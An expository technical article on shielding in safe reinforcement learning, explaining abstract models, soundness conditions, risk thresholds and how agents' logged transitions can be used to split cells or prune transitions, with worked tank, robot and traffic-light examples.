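# Using a reinforcement learner's experience to refine abstract shield models

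## Shields and the abstract models they rely on

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. Because it learns by trying actions, an agent that flies a drone or runs a pump will eventually try something harmful. A shield is a component that limits the agent, both during and after training, to actions that are safe according to a model of the environment and a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen.

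A shield depends on its model, which is nearly always simpler than the environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview for Communications of the ACM, that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, so if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. A model may also include dangers that do not exist, which makes the shield block harmless actions. This mistake is less alarming but common. A growing group of methods corrects the model using the long record of what the agent's actions led to during training, so that the shield blocks fewer harmless actions or catches more dangerous ones.

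### The tank and its models

The standard model in the field is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a fixed probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from the control of reactive systems to reinforcement learning. One of its examples, slightly simplified here, is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. At each step the agent opens or closes the inlet valve. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres, and 0 or 1 litres flow out whether the valve is open or closed. The agent controls neither amount. Opening the valve therefore changes the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres, and closing it changes the level by 0 or −1. The tank must neither fill nor empty, so the level, in whole litres, has to stay between 1 and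 99. The agent has something to learn because the heater's energy use depends on the level in an unknown way.

A shield rarely works with the environment's full state. An abstraction map assigns each concrete state, a state of the real environment, to an abstract state, or cell, that represents a set of concrete states. Some maps leave out details that don't affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) does this, and its models are at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. Other maps group nearby values, such as all levels from 90 to 99 litres. In TempestPy, the software library described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the user writes the map as a short Python function from observations to model states.

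Grouping states is safe as long as the abstract model is an over-approximation: it allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, give the usual rule for cells. Cell C has a transition to cell C′ under action a if at least one concrete state in C can reach at least one concrete state in C′ by that action. They state a theorem that carries safety over from the cells to the real system: a shield that is safe for the cell model stays safe when each concrete state simply inherits the allowed actions of its cell. The reason is short. Every real step appears somewhere among the model's transitions, so a strategy that copes with all of those copes with the real ones. (The theorem concerns the exact transitions. The Coshy tool finds them by simulating sample points from each cell, and can miss some.)

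A shield with this property is sound. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which a shield is sound if every policy that keeps to its permitted choices meets the specification in the real environment, not just in the model. Soundness puts no limit on how much the shield blocks. Blocking safe actions is called conservatism, and a sound shield can be so conservative that it is nearly useless.

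### From specification to allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata, each a small machine that reads events one by one and moves among a fixed number of internal states.

One automaton encodes the specification. It reads each observation together with the agent's action, and enters an error state if they violate the specification. For the tank, it needs only one ordinary state besides the error state, because the current level is enough to detect a violation. Some requirements need memory. In one of the grid-world tests, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count the steps it spends there.

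The other automaton is the abstract model. It reads the same pairs and tracks how the environment can evolve, and it has its own error state for sequences that the model rules out. Because the model must over-approximate the real MDP, no sequence that the MDP can produce may end in that state.

The construction then combines the two automata into a game. Each state of this product game pairs the current state of the specification automaton with the current state of the model. The environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata move. The agent wins if the specification automaton never reaches its error state, or if the environment departs from the model first, since the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. The construction uses no probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may do the worst thing the model allows.

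Solving the game means finding the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The algorithm Könighofer and colleagues describe works backwards from the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set in one step, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are the winning region, and finding them takes time linear in the size of the game graph. In their example, a drone flies near a building in a gusty wind. The first pass adds the positions from which the wind can force a crash in one step, and later passes add those from which it needs two steps, then three. In the tank, every level from 1 to 99 litres is winning, because the agent can close the valve at 99 litres and open it at 1 litre.

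The last step produces the table of allowed actions. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region, whatever the environment does next. If the model tracks the level in whole litres, the agent must open the valve at 1 litre, must close it at 98 and 99, and may do either in between. The tank in the original paper has one more requirement on the valve, which brings its game to 602 states and makes its shield intervene earlier.

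Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct for every environment that fits the model and that it interferes minimally, given that model. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some MDP, consistent with the abstract model and with everything observed so far, in which that action would leave a positive probability of violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. That MDP need not be the real one, so a better model can still allow many of the actions this shield blocks.

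The finished table can be used as a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or as a post-shield, which replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Pre-shields suit learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and many popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shields work with any learner, even one with a fixed policy, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that they can disrupt learning unless the learner credits the reward to the action that was executed. A post-shield must also stay on after training because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

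In four test domains in the original paper, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. However, the grid-world models were exact, so those runs don't show what is lost by using a coarse model.

### What one coarse cell costs

Suppose the tank's model records only which cell the level is in, with cells 1–9, 10–19, and so on up to 90–99. Opening the valve at 98 litres can bring the tank to 100. A cell has a transition if any level in it does, so the whole cell 90–99 has a transition to "full" under opening. The shield allows an action in a cell only if every cell it can lead to is safe, so it forbids opening everywhere from 90 to 99, even though a single opening at 90 litres cannot take the level past 92. The bottom cell has the same problem with closing, since closing the valve at 1 litre can empty the tank.

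| Level (litres) | Allowed with single-litre states | Allowed with the coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open |
| 2–9 | open, close | open |
| 10–89 | open, close | open, close |
| 90–97 | open, close | close |
| 98–99 | close | close |

The coarse shield is sound, but it blocks a safe action at 16 of the 99 levels. These blocks restrict the agent slightly more than the table suggests. An agent that starts below 90 litres can never get past 91, because it can reach at most 91 from 89 and may not open the valve again until the level has dropped. If the heater costs least to run at 95 litres, this agent will not learn that.

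An even coarser model, with a single cell for levels 1–99, would have a transition to "full" under opening and one to "empty" under closing. Neither action would be allowed, so the winning region would be empty and there would be no shield. But three cells (1, 2–97 and 98–99) give the same permissions as 99 separate levels, so the position of the boundaries matters more than their number. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports the same problem with regular grids. A grid that fits the system's dynamics badly produces many extra transitions and an overly conservative shield. In extreme cases, no grid in the original state space yields a shield, although a simple grid works after a change of coordinates.

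### Allowing a little risk

A shield of the kind described so far treats a one-in-a-million chance of an accident the same as a certain accident. If sensors sometimes fail, it may have to block every action. Jansen and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities in the model and compared actions by their risk. Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a chosen δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

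Könighofer and colleagues and the TempestPy library use an absolute threshold instead, together with a horizon, a number of steps h to look ahead. Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps, if the agent acts as safely as it can. For an unsafe state this is 1. For any other state x_0(s) = 0, and

x_h(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum is the risk of action a, and the shield permits a if the risk is at most a threshold ε. The horizon is there because almost any small risk becomes a certainty given unlimited time, which would bring back the old conservatism. An example in Pranger and Könighofer uses h = 15 and ε = 0.05. If no action passes, their shield falls back on the least risky ones.

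As an example with invented probabilities, suppose an open valve delivers 2 litres to the tank with probability 0.1 and, independently, nothing flows out with probability 0.5. Opening the valve at 98 litres then fills the tank with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and opening it at 99 litres does so with probability 0.55. With ε = 0.05, the agent may open the valve at 98 litres but not at 99.

Allowing a shield to tolerate some risk can improve an agent's performance. In a drone simulation with a 5 per cent chance of being blown off course, Könighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the agent to take a long detour around a building. With the two tolerant shields, the agent flew between the buildings, learned faster and received more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

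The threshold limits the risk of each decision, though, not of the whole run. An agent that opens the valve at 98 litres on twenty separate occasions fills the tank at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64 per cent, and the shield permits every one of those openings. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a better formula cannot fully solve this problem. For example, chance might send the agent left or right with equal probability, with a risky action on either side that leads to certain disaster. If the overall limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5, a policy can take the risky action on either side alone, but not on both. A shield that observes only the branch the agent has reached therefore cannot guarantee the limit without interfering with at least one safe policy.

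Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent divide a budget of permitted risk among the possible next states (all of it to the left, for instance) each time it chooses an action. The shield allows only choices whose expected next budget does not exceed the current one. This guarantees the overall limit, but the shield needs memory.

### The refinement loop

All these constructions take the model as given. Jansen and colleagues did learn part of theirs from data, namely how the opponents in a game behave, but they finished learning before they computed the shield. In a refinement loop the two alternate:

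1. The agent acts under the current shield.
2. A log records each concrete state, the action and the concrete state that followed.
3. An algorithm revises the model in the light of the log.
4. A solver recomputes the winning region or the risks, and the new table of allowed actions replaces the old one.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible next states are known but their probabilities are not. While the agent trains, they count how often each action leads to each next state, estimate the probabilities from these counts (as single numbers or intervals), and pass the estimates to PRISM, a program that computes the kind of risks defined above. Other methods revise the model in step 3 by splitting a cell in two or by pruning, which means removing a transition or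 a whole candidate model from the possibilities the shield accounts for.

The log has to keep concrete states, because an entry such as "90–99, open, 90–99" doesn't show where to split the cell. The log also contains only actions that the current shield allows, so under the coarse tank model it never records what happens when the valve opens at 92 litres. Finally, every new table changes the problem that the agent is trying to solve. Könighofer and colleagues note that the standard argument for why a shielded learner converges on a good policy assumes fixed restrictions.

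### Counterexamples and observed transitions

The idea of repairing a model that is too coarse predates shielded learning. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues start with a coarse model of a program and use a solver to search it for a violation. If the violation is spurious, meaning that it arises only because the model groups states together, it shows where to refine the model. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extended the method to control problems, where a counterexample is a whole strategy for the environment rather than a single bad run. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) extended it to games that also involve chance.

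In the one-cell tank, for example, the solver finds that the agent loses and returns a spoiling strategy for the environment, which fills the tank if the agent opens the valve and empties it if the agent closes the valve. Comparing this strategy with the concrete model shows that the tank can become full in one step only from 98 or 99 litres, and empty only from 1 litre. The strategy is impossible at 50 litres, so the counterexample is spurious there. Splitting the cell along these lines yields the three well-placed cells from before, without anyone operating the tank.

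The method stops as soon as the agent has a winning strategy. The model with cells of about ten litres already provides one, so the method would leave the 90–99 cell unchanged, even though the shield unnecessarily blocks opening at eight of its levels. Refinement from experience also targets this remaining conservatism.

A more basic difference is the source of the information. The check for spuriousness needs a concrete model, which already specifies that the valve delivers 1 or 2 litres. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only its log, with entries such as "92 litres, open, 93 litres". A solver's counterexample is derived from the model and may not correspond to anything real. A logged transition did happen, barring sensor faults, so it cannot be spurious in that way. But the solver considers everything the model allows, whereas a log entry records only one outcome. The entry above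 shows that the level can rise from 92 to 93 litres, but without the flow figures it does not rule out a jump to 100.

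## What observed transitions can prove about a model

To block fewer actions, a shield needs a model that rules out more outcomes, but an agent's log records only outcomes that occurred. The changes a log can justify depend on what the safety proof requires of the model.

### The soundness condition

Over-approximation is only half of the condition. The other half covers the agent's side, because a shield is worthless if it relies on an action that the agent cannot take. Write α for the abstraction map, so that α(s) is the cell of the concrete state s. For every s, and every action a that the model offers in α(s), two things must hold:

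1. The agent can really take a in s.
2. For every next state s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0, the model has a transition from α(s) to α(s′) under a.

The model may therefore omit actions that the agent has and add reactions that the environment never produces, but it must not add actions or omit reactions. Computer scientists call this relation an alternating simulation because it treats the two players in opposite ways. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) credits Alur and colleagues (1998) with proving that this relation is enough to guarantee that any controller that works on the abstract model has a valid counterpart for the real system.

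The general definition is looser than the two conditions above, since it lets the real action differ from the abstract one. A shield may not have enough information to find the matching real action. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) gives a small example in which the abstract strategy works only if the controller takes different actions in two concrete states, which a controller that observes only the abstract state can't do. A shield looks up its table by cell, so it needs the stricter definition that Reissig, Weber and Rungger introduced in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), where the real system executes exactly the action chosen in the model. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) proves that mapping each state to its cell gives a feedback refinement relation when the cells partition the state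 space and the transitions come from the method's own construction.

Calbert and colleagues also prove a converse: if the transfer works for every abstract controller, the corresponding relation must hold, so no weaker condition can guarantee the transfer for all of them. A model with a gap may still be good enough for one specification. For example, a tank model can omit a jump from 50 to 53 litres without harm if the only danger is at 100.

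### Why a winning strategy carries over

We prove this one agent step at a time. Let W be the winning region of the abstract model, and suppose no cell in W contains an unsafe concrete state. Now suppose the agent is in a concrete state s whose cell is in W.

The shield permits an action only if every transition in the model from α(s) under that action ends in W. At least one action is permitted because α(s) is winning, and by condition 1 the agent can take it. The agent takes a permitted action and the environment moves to s′. By condition 2, the model contains the transition from α(s) to α(s′) under that action, so α(s′) is also in W. The same argument applies from s′, so a run that starts in W never leaves it.

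*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) proves a version for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Any strategy that wins the abstract game yields at least one strategy that wins the real game using only the agent's observations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a similar result for probabilistic shields. A shield computed from a set of candidate probabilities is sound for the unknown MDP if the set contains the true probabilities.

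The step-by-step proof does not depend on how likely a transition is. If the model is missing a real transition, condition 2 fails, even if that transition has a probability of one in a million. Extra transitions can reduce the number of actions the shield permits, but they never invalidate the proof.

A shield may also stop blocking unsafe actions after the model has failed. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the agent. In their tank game, they merge all such departures into a single "paradise" state from which the agent always wins, so the shield permits every action once the tank has done something the model excludes.

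### Adding an observed transition

Suppose the tank's model tracks single litres and allows an open valve to raise the level by 0, 1 or 2, but the log contains the entry "60 litres, open, 63 litres". Unless a sensor failed, this one entry shows that condition 2 is false. Adding the transition from 60 to 63 repairs the gap. Such an edit is always sound, because it can only enlarge what the model allows. The winning region stays the same or shrinks, and the shield may block a dangerous action it used to allow.

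The repaired model still has no transition from 97 to 100, although whatever let in the third litre at 60 could presumably do the same at 97. To add that transition, an engineer has to assume that the valve behaves the same way at all levels. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of valves and not from the log. Without it, the engineer would have no evidence of a jump from 97 to 100 until the tank had already filled.

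In a model with cells of about ten litres, the same entry changes nothing, because 60 and 63 lie in one cell.

### Splitting the top cell of the tank

The coarse shield forbids opening anywhere in the cell 90–99, although only 98 and 99 litres are dangerous. The obvious fix is to split the cell into 90–97 and 98–99.

Splitting a cell takes two steps. The first copies every transition into or out of the old cell, here 90–99, to both new cells. This is certainly sound, but it gains nothing by itself because both halves still have a transition to "full". The second step makes the model more precise by deleting the copies that do not apply. A deletion is sound only if no concrete state in the new cell can make that move, and showing this requires a valid bound on the dynamics.

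For the tank, the known inflow and outflow supply such a bound. Recomputing the transitions of both new cells from them gives:

| Cell | Opening leads to | Closing leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–99, before the split | 90–99, full | 80–89, 90–99 | close |
| 90–97 | 90–97, 98–99 | 80–89, 90–97 | open, close |
| 98–99 | 98–99, full | 90–97, 98–99 | close |

Opening the valve at 97 litres reaches at most 99, so the lower cell, 90–97, loses its transition to "full". The transitions from cells that led into 90–99 also need to be rechecked. Opening at 89 litres reaches at most 91, so the cell 80–89 keeps a transition to 90–97 and drops the one to 98–99. The new shield permits opening at eight levels where the old one forbade it, so an agent can now learn what the heater costs at 95 litres. Splitting the bottom cell into 1 and 2–9 recovers the other eight levels in the same way.

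At most, the log suggested where to cut, for instance because it contained no rise of more than 2 litres. The choice of cut needs no guarantee, since even a badly placed cut is sound if the transitions are recomputed correctly. The split's soundness depends on the 2-litre figure, which here comes from a description of the valve.

### Removing a transition that nobody has seen

If no such description exists, the log can't prove the figure. The agent may have opened the valve 300 times below 90 litres without the level ever rising by more than 2 litres, but a larger rise could still be possible, so these observations alone don't justify splitting the cell as above.

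Suppose that a pressure surge in the supply pipe makes the level rise by 3 litres in 0.5 per cent of all openings. If the openings are independent, the chance that 300 of them contain no surge is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. The log would then be fully consistent with the designer's conclusion, even though the conclusion is wrong. A surge takes the tank from 97 to 100 litres, but the new model lacks that transition, so the new shield permits opening the valve at 97. An agent that tends to keep the tank at that level will open the valve there repeatedly, and after 139 such openings the tank is more likely than not to have filled.

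The old shield would still have been safe. With ten-litre cells, a rise of 3 produces no transition that a rise of 2 doesn't, and the shield already forbade opening from 90 upwards. The coarse model was sound even for a surge its designer had never considered. Refining the model made the shield less conservative but also removed this safety margin.

Learned models outside shielding have the same problem. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, had language models write simulators for simple physical systems, such as a cart that can hit a wall, from sampled runs. An acceptance test then compared each simulator with sampled transitions, and a planner used the simulator to choose actions. If a run hits the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, the formula used above for the surge. For the cart and a similar pendulum, every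 sample without a collision led to a simulator that passed the test but had no wall. The planner then drove the cart towards a large reward behind the wall and left it stuck against the wall.

The planner was searching for reward, and Aguilar Martín estimates that only about 2 per cent of its queries fell in the region where the acceptance test was provably informative. A reinforcement learner behind a newly loosened shield is similar, because any reward in the newly allowed states draws it to the part of the model with the least supporting evidence.

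Some shields are designed to allow actions without evidence that they are safe. The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model and allows actions that the agent has never tried, because blocking them would stop the agent from exploring. It is meant to reduce the number of accidents during training, which is reasonable in a simulator but does not make the shield sound.

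### What a run of zero counts rules out

Never having seen a transition does tell us something about its probability. Suppose an action leads to a certain next state with unknown probability p, and n independent trials never produce it. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. For large p it is tiny, so one can reject every p for which it falls below a chosen error allowance δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives the largest probability that survives:

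p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is almost exactly 3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a surge | Upper bound on its probability (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 0.5% surge throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10 million |

After 300 trials the bound is still twice the true probability of the surge. The bound falls below 0.5 per cent after 598 trials without a surge, and below one in a million after about three million.

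This bound is the one-sided, zero-count case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) found the interval tighter than the main alternatives when the observed frequency is near 0 or 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the more common two-sided version, which divides the error allowance between the two ends of the range and so raises the bound after 300 trials from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Both versions assume that every trial has the same chance of producing the transition, which may not hold when a cell groups states with different dangers.

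A shield that tolerates some risk can use such a bound directly. If 300 openings at 97 litres have never filled the tank, the probability that one more will fill it is at most about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A shield that allows a 5 per cent risk at the next step may therefore permit the opening. The bound never reaches zero, so it does not help a shield that must rule out overflow entirely.

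More data cannot close this gap in general. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance of coming up on each toss and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails can show which is true.

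Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that no sample size computed only from the number of states, the number of actions and the allowed error probability δ is enough to certify, for all MDPs, that a fixed policy reaches its goal with probability 1. In their three-state example, the process can enter a state from which it moves to the goal with only a small probability q at each step. Until this move is observed, the samples are also consistent with an environment in which it never happens. Observing it with probability at least 1 − δ takes at least about ln δ / ln(1 − q) samples, which grows without limit as q shrinks.

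The theorem is about certificates for reaching a goal, but its argument transfers easily to shields if the hidden transition leads to disaster instead of the goal. Suppose two tanks are identical except that one surges with probability q at each opening. With probability (1 − q)^n, that tank produces no surge in n openings, and its log looks the same as the other tank's. A shield that permits opening at 97 litres is sound only for the tank without surges.

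One option is to accept a weaker guarantee, and the other is to make stronger assumptions. Two papers take the first option. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) builds abstract models from sampled transitions and replaces the alternating simulation with a probably approximately correct (PAC) version, which relates the model to the real system only up to a stated accuracy and confidence. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) give a PAC guarantee that a model built from sampled trajectories includes all behaviours of the real system.

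### Assuming a minimum probability

The most common extra assumption is a known lower bound, p_min > 0, on the probability of every transition that can happen. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses this bound for systems without actions, to decide when a simulation has entered a set of states that it can never leave. If there were an exit from the set, the probability of not taking it in k visits to the state it starts from would be at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, this probability is below 1 per cent after 500 visits.

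Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, carried the argument over to models with actions. Solving (1 − p_min)^n ≤ δ for n gives the number of samples needed:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 299. If the agent has taken the same action in the same state 299 times and never reached a particular next state, such as "full", the designer may remove that transition from the model at 95 per cent confidence.

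A real model has many transitions, and the designer usually wants all the removals to be correct. The simplest approach is to divide the error allowance equally among the transitions, since the chance of at least one mistake is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. With p_min = 0.01, an action can have at most 100 possible next states, so ten state–action pairs have at most 1,000 transitions between them. Each transition then gets an allowance of 0.00005, and the required number of samples rises from 299 to 986 per pair. For a million transitions, it would be 1,673. The required number of samples therefore depends much more on p_min than on the size of the model. At p_min = 0.001, even a single transition requires 2,995 samples.

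Kueffner et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. describe a different test, which adds up lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition to exist. This rules out all unseen next states at once, but it can take far more data. If opening the valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a rough calculation with p_min = 0.01 gives about 70,000 samples, because the total uncertainty about the three common outcomes has to fall below 1 per cent.

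All these numbers depend on p_min being right. In the tank with the 0.5 per cent surge, a p_min of 0.01 is too high. After 299 openings, the probability that the log contains no surge is about 22 per cent, while the formula gives an error of at most 5 per cent. A log without a surge provides no evidence that p_min is wrong.

Daca and colleagues call the assumption light in many realistic scenarios and give two examples of where a trustworthy value could come from. Chemists typically know bounds on the reaction rates in the systems they study. If a system has been modelled in the language of the PRISM model checker, one can read the smallest probability from the model's text without building the state space. The second example fits a reinforcement learner that trains in a simulator with explicit probabilities, but it helps with a physical tank only if the simulator is known to include the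 tank's rare faults.

For physical systems, the assumption is hard to defend for faults, which are where a shield needs it. Kueffner and colleagues cite error rates as an example where a lower bound is difficult to obtain. Setting p_min = 0.01 for the tank assumes that every fault that can occur when the valve opens does so in at least one opening in a hundred. Engineers work to make faults rarer than that, and each improvement makes the assumption less plausible. A valid p_min also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. If the level is measured in tenths of a litre, the same inflow spreads over more next states, and the smallest probability among them can only stay the same or fall.

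An engineer may find it easier to say which transitions can happen than how often they do. Kueffner and colleagues note that one may know which transitions are possible even when error rates are uncertain. In the tank, a flow limiter that physically cannot pass more than 2 litres per step would justify the split at 97 litres without any samples.

Even partial knowledge of this kind helps. Ashok and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm on 16 test cases. Both had p_min, but one also had the number of possible next states for each action, so it could stop looking for more once it had seen them all. After 30 minutes, that version had narrowed its probability estimate to a range of less than 0.1 in every case, while the version with only p_min still had the full range from 0 to 1 in five.

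## Splitting abstract states that prove too coarse

Splitting the tank's top cell was easy because the designer already knew how far the level could rise, which determined where to cut and which transitions the new cells had. An algorithm that has only a log must first find the cells worth splitting, then work out where to cut them and which transitions the new cells have. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* notes that refining the whole grid instead quickly becomes infeasible. Halving the cell width in each of six dimensions, for example, multiplies the number of cells by 64.

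### From a mixed cell to a new shield

Suppose a warehouse robot's shield uses a map with cells two metres wide. The robot's log contains 40 attempts to drive north from one cell, and in 8 of them the robot slid sideways into a forklift lane.

The algorithm first has to check whether the outcome depends on where in the cell the robot started. Mixed outcomes alone don't show this, since the whole floor might be slippery enough to cause a slide one time in five, but the log also records the exact starting positions. Suppose 20 attempts started in the western half and 20 in the eastern half, and all 8 slides happened in the west. If the floor were equally slippery everywhere, the chance of this would be about 1 in 600, so the cell probably contains two kinds of floor. This test is unnecessary in a deterministic environment, where different outcomes of the same action must come from different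 concrete states.

A simple rule for placing the boundary is to cut the cell in the middle of its longest side. A more careful rule tries every threshold between two logged positions and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will separate the outcomes by chance, so the figure of 1 in 600 holds only if the designer fixed the boundary before looking at the outcomes.

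The algorithm then reassigns the stored transitions. Each one that started in the old cell moves to the half containing its starting position, and each one that ended there moves to the half containing its end position, so the neighbouring cells also need new counts.

Finally, a solver recomputes the transitions and the shield. The estimated risk of sliding was 20 per cent for the whole cell, and is now 40 per cent in the west and zero in the east. If the shield uses these estimates directly and tolerates a risk of 10 per cent, it now allows driving north in the eastern half, which it used to block. If it tolerates 25 per cent, it used to allow driving north everywhere but now blocks it in the west, where the average had understated the risk. A more cautious shield may gain nothing from the split at first, because each half keeps only half the data. Even 20 attempts without a slide still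 allow a risk of up to 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

A mixed cell also undermines guarantees that rest on learned probabilities. The soundness theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the learned set to contain the true probabilities of moving from cell to cell. The warehouse cell has no single true value for these probabilities, because the average depends on where the robot usually starts. If a new policy brings the robot in from the west more often, the risk rises even though the floor is the same. To prove that their shield also permits nearly optimal behaviour, they make the stronger assumption that the sequence of cells and actions determines exactly which concrete states the agent has passed through.

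### Splitting to earn more reward

Early methods for splitting states from data were meant to improve reward or reach a goal, not to prevent accidents. *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning* (Uther and Veloso, 1998) extended the U Tree algorithm to continuous states, with no initial grid. The extended algorithm borrows from regression trees, which repeatedly split a data set at a threshold on one variable so that the values to be predicted vary less on each side.

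*The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces*, by Moore, comes closer to the logic of a shield. From each cell, a robot can aim at the centre of any neighbouring cell, and a database records where it ends up. The planner then solves a game in which an imagined adversary picks, for each choice, the recorded outcome that delays the robot most. A cell is losing if the adversary can keep the robot from the goal forever. When the robot enters a losing cell, the algorithm collects all the losing cells connected to it and splits those that border a non-losing region along their longest side. Small cells therefore build up around narrow gaps, while open areas stay coarse. A simulated snake-like robot with nine joints settled on a way past a barrier after seven trials, with 85 cells.

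Moore assumes deterministic dynamics and lets the adversary choose only outcomes that have already happened, so the game omits real transitions until the robot experiences them. In a simulated maze, this leads to a collision with a wall, but a shield built the same way would fail the over-approximation condition from the start.

More recent work has better ways to detect a mixed cell. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava, 2025) uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted for an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state. Early in training, the method splits cells in which these errors vary widely. As the agent's value estimates become more reliable, the method gives more weight to the spread of the estimates themselves. It also splits the ranges of action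 parameters, such as how far to move, so that the agent can move precisely in a corridor and roughly in an open room. In the paper's tests, the agent learned from far fewer samples than competing methods. But two halves of a cell can have the same expected reward and different dangers, and a test based on value would not split such a cell.

### Raising caps as traffic grows

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues applied refinement from observations to shields in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). In their main example, a traffic light controller proposes which direction gets the green light next, and the shield passes the command on or overrules it. A state consists of the number of cars waiting on the north, south, east and west roads, plus the controller's current command.

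Queues have no fixed maximum, so the full model has infinitely many states. Pranger and colleagues make it finite by capping the queue length on each road. With a cap of 3, every queue of three or more cars counts as 3. At each update, the algorithm raises the cap to the longest queue observed since the last update if that queue exceeds the cap. Raising a cap from 3 to 5 splits the cell "3 or more" into "3", "4" and "5 or more". The algorithm doesn't test whether longer queues behave differently before splitting a cell, and it never lowers a cap.

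The algorithm keeps its estimates in the uncapped model and derives a new capped model from them each time, so no one has to reassign stored transitions. It represents the estimates with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The distribution has one count α_j for each possible next state j. Every count starts at 1, and the estimated probability of state j is α_j divided by the sum of the counts. After each observation, the algorithm multiplies every count by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the state that occurred. Old observations fade, so the estimates can follow changing traffic.

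In the paper's example, each of the four queues can change by at most one car and the controller has two commands, so there are 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible next states. With λ = 0.9, one observation raises the estimate for the observed state from about 0.006 to 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013.

The traffic experiments used λ = 0.3, which discounts old observations very quickly. Under this rule, the counts for a state and action eventually sum to about 1/(1 − λ), or 1.4. The latest observation contributes 1 of that, so it accounts for about 70 per cent of the estimated probability. Pranger and colleagues found that other values of λ made little difference to waiting times, but a safety shield would work poorly if its estimates lost nearly all trace of a rare accident after a handful of uneventful observations.

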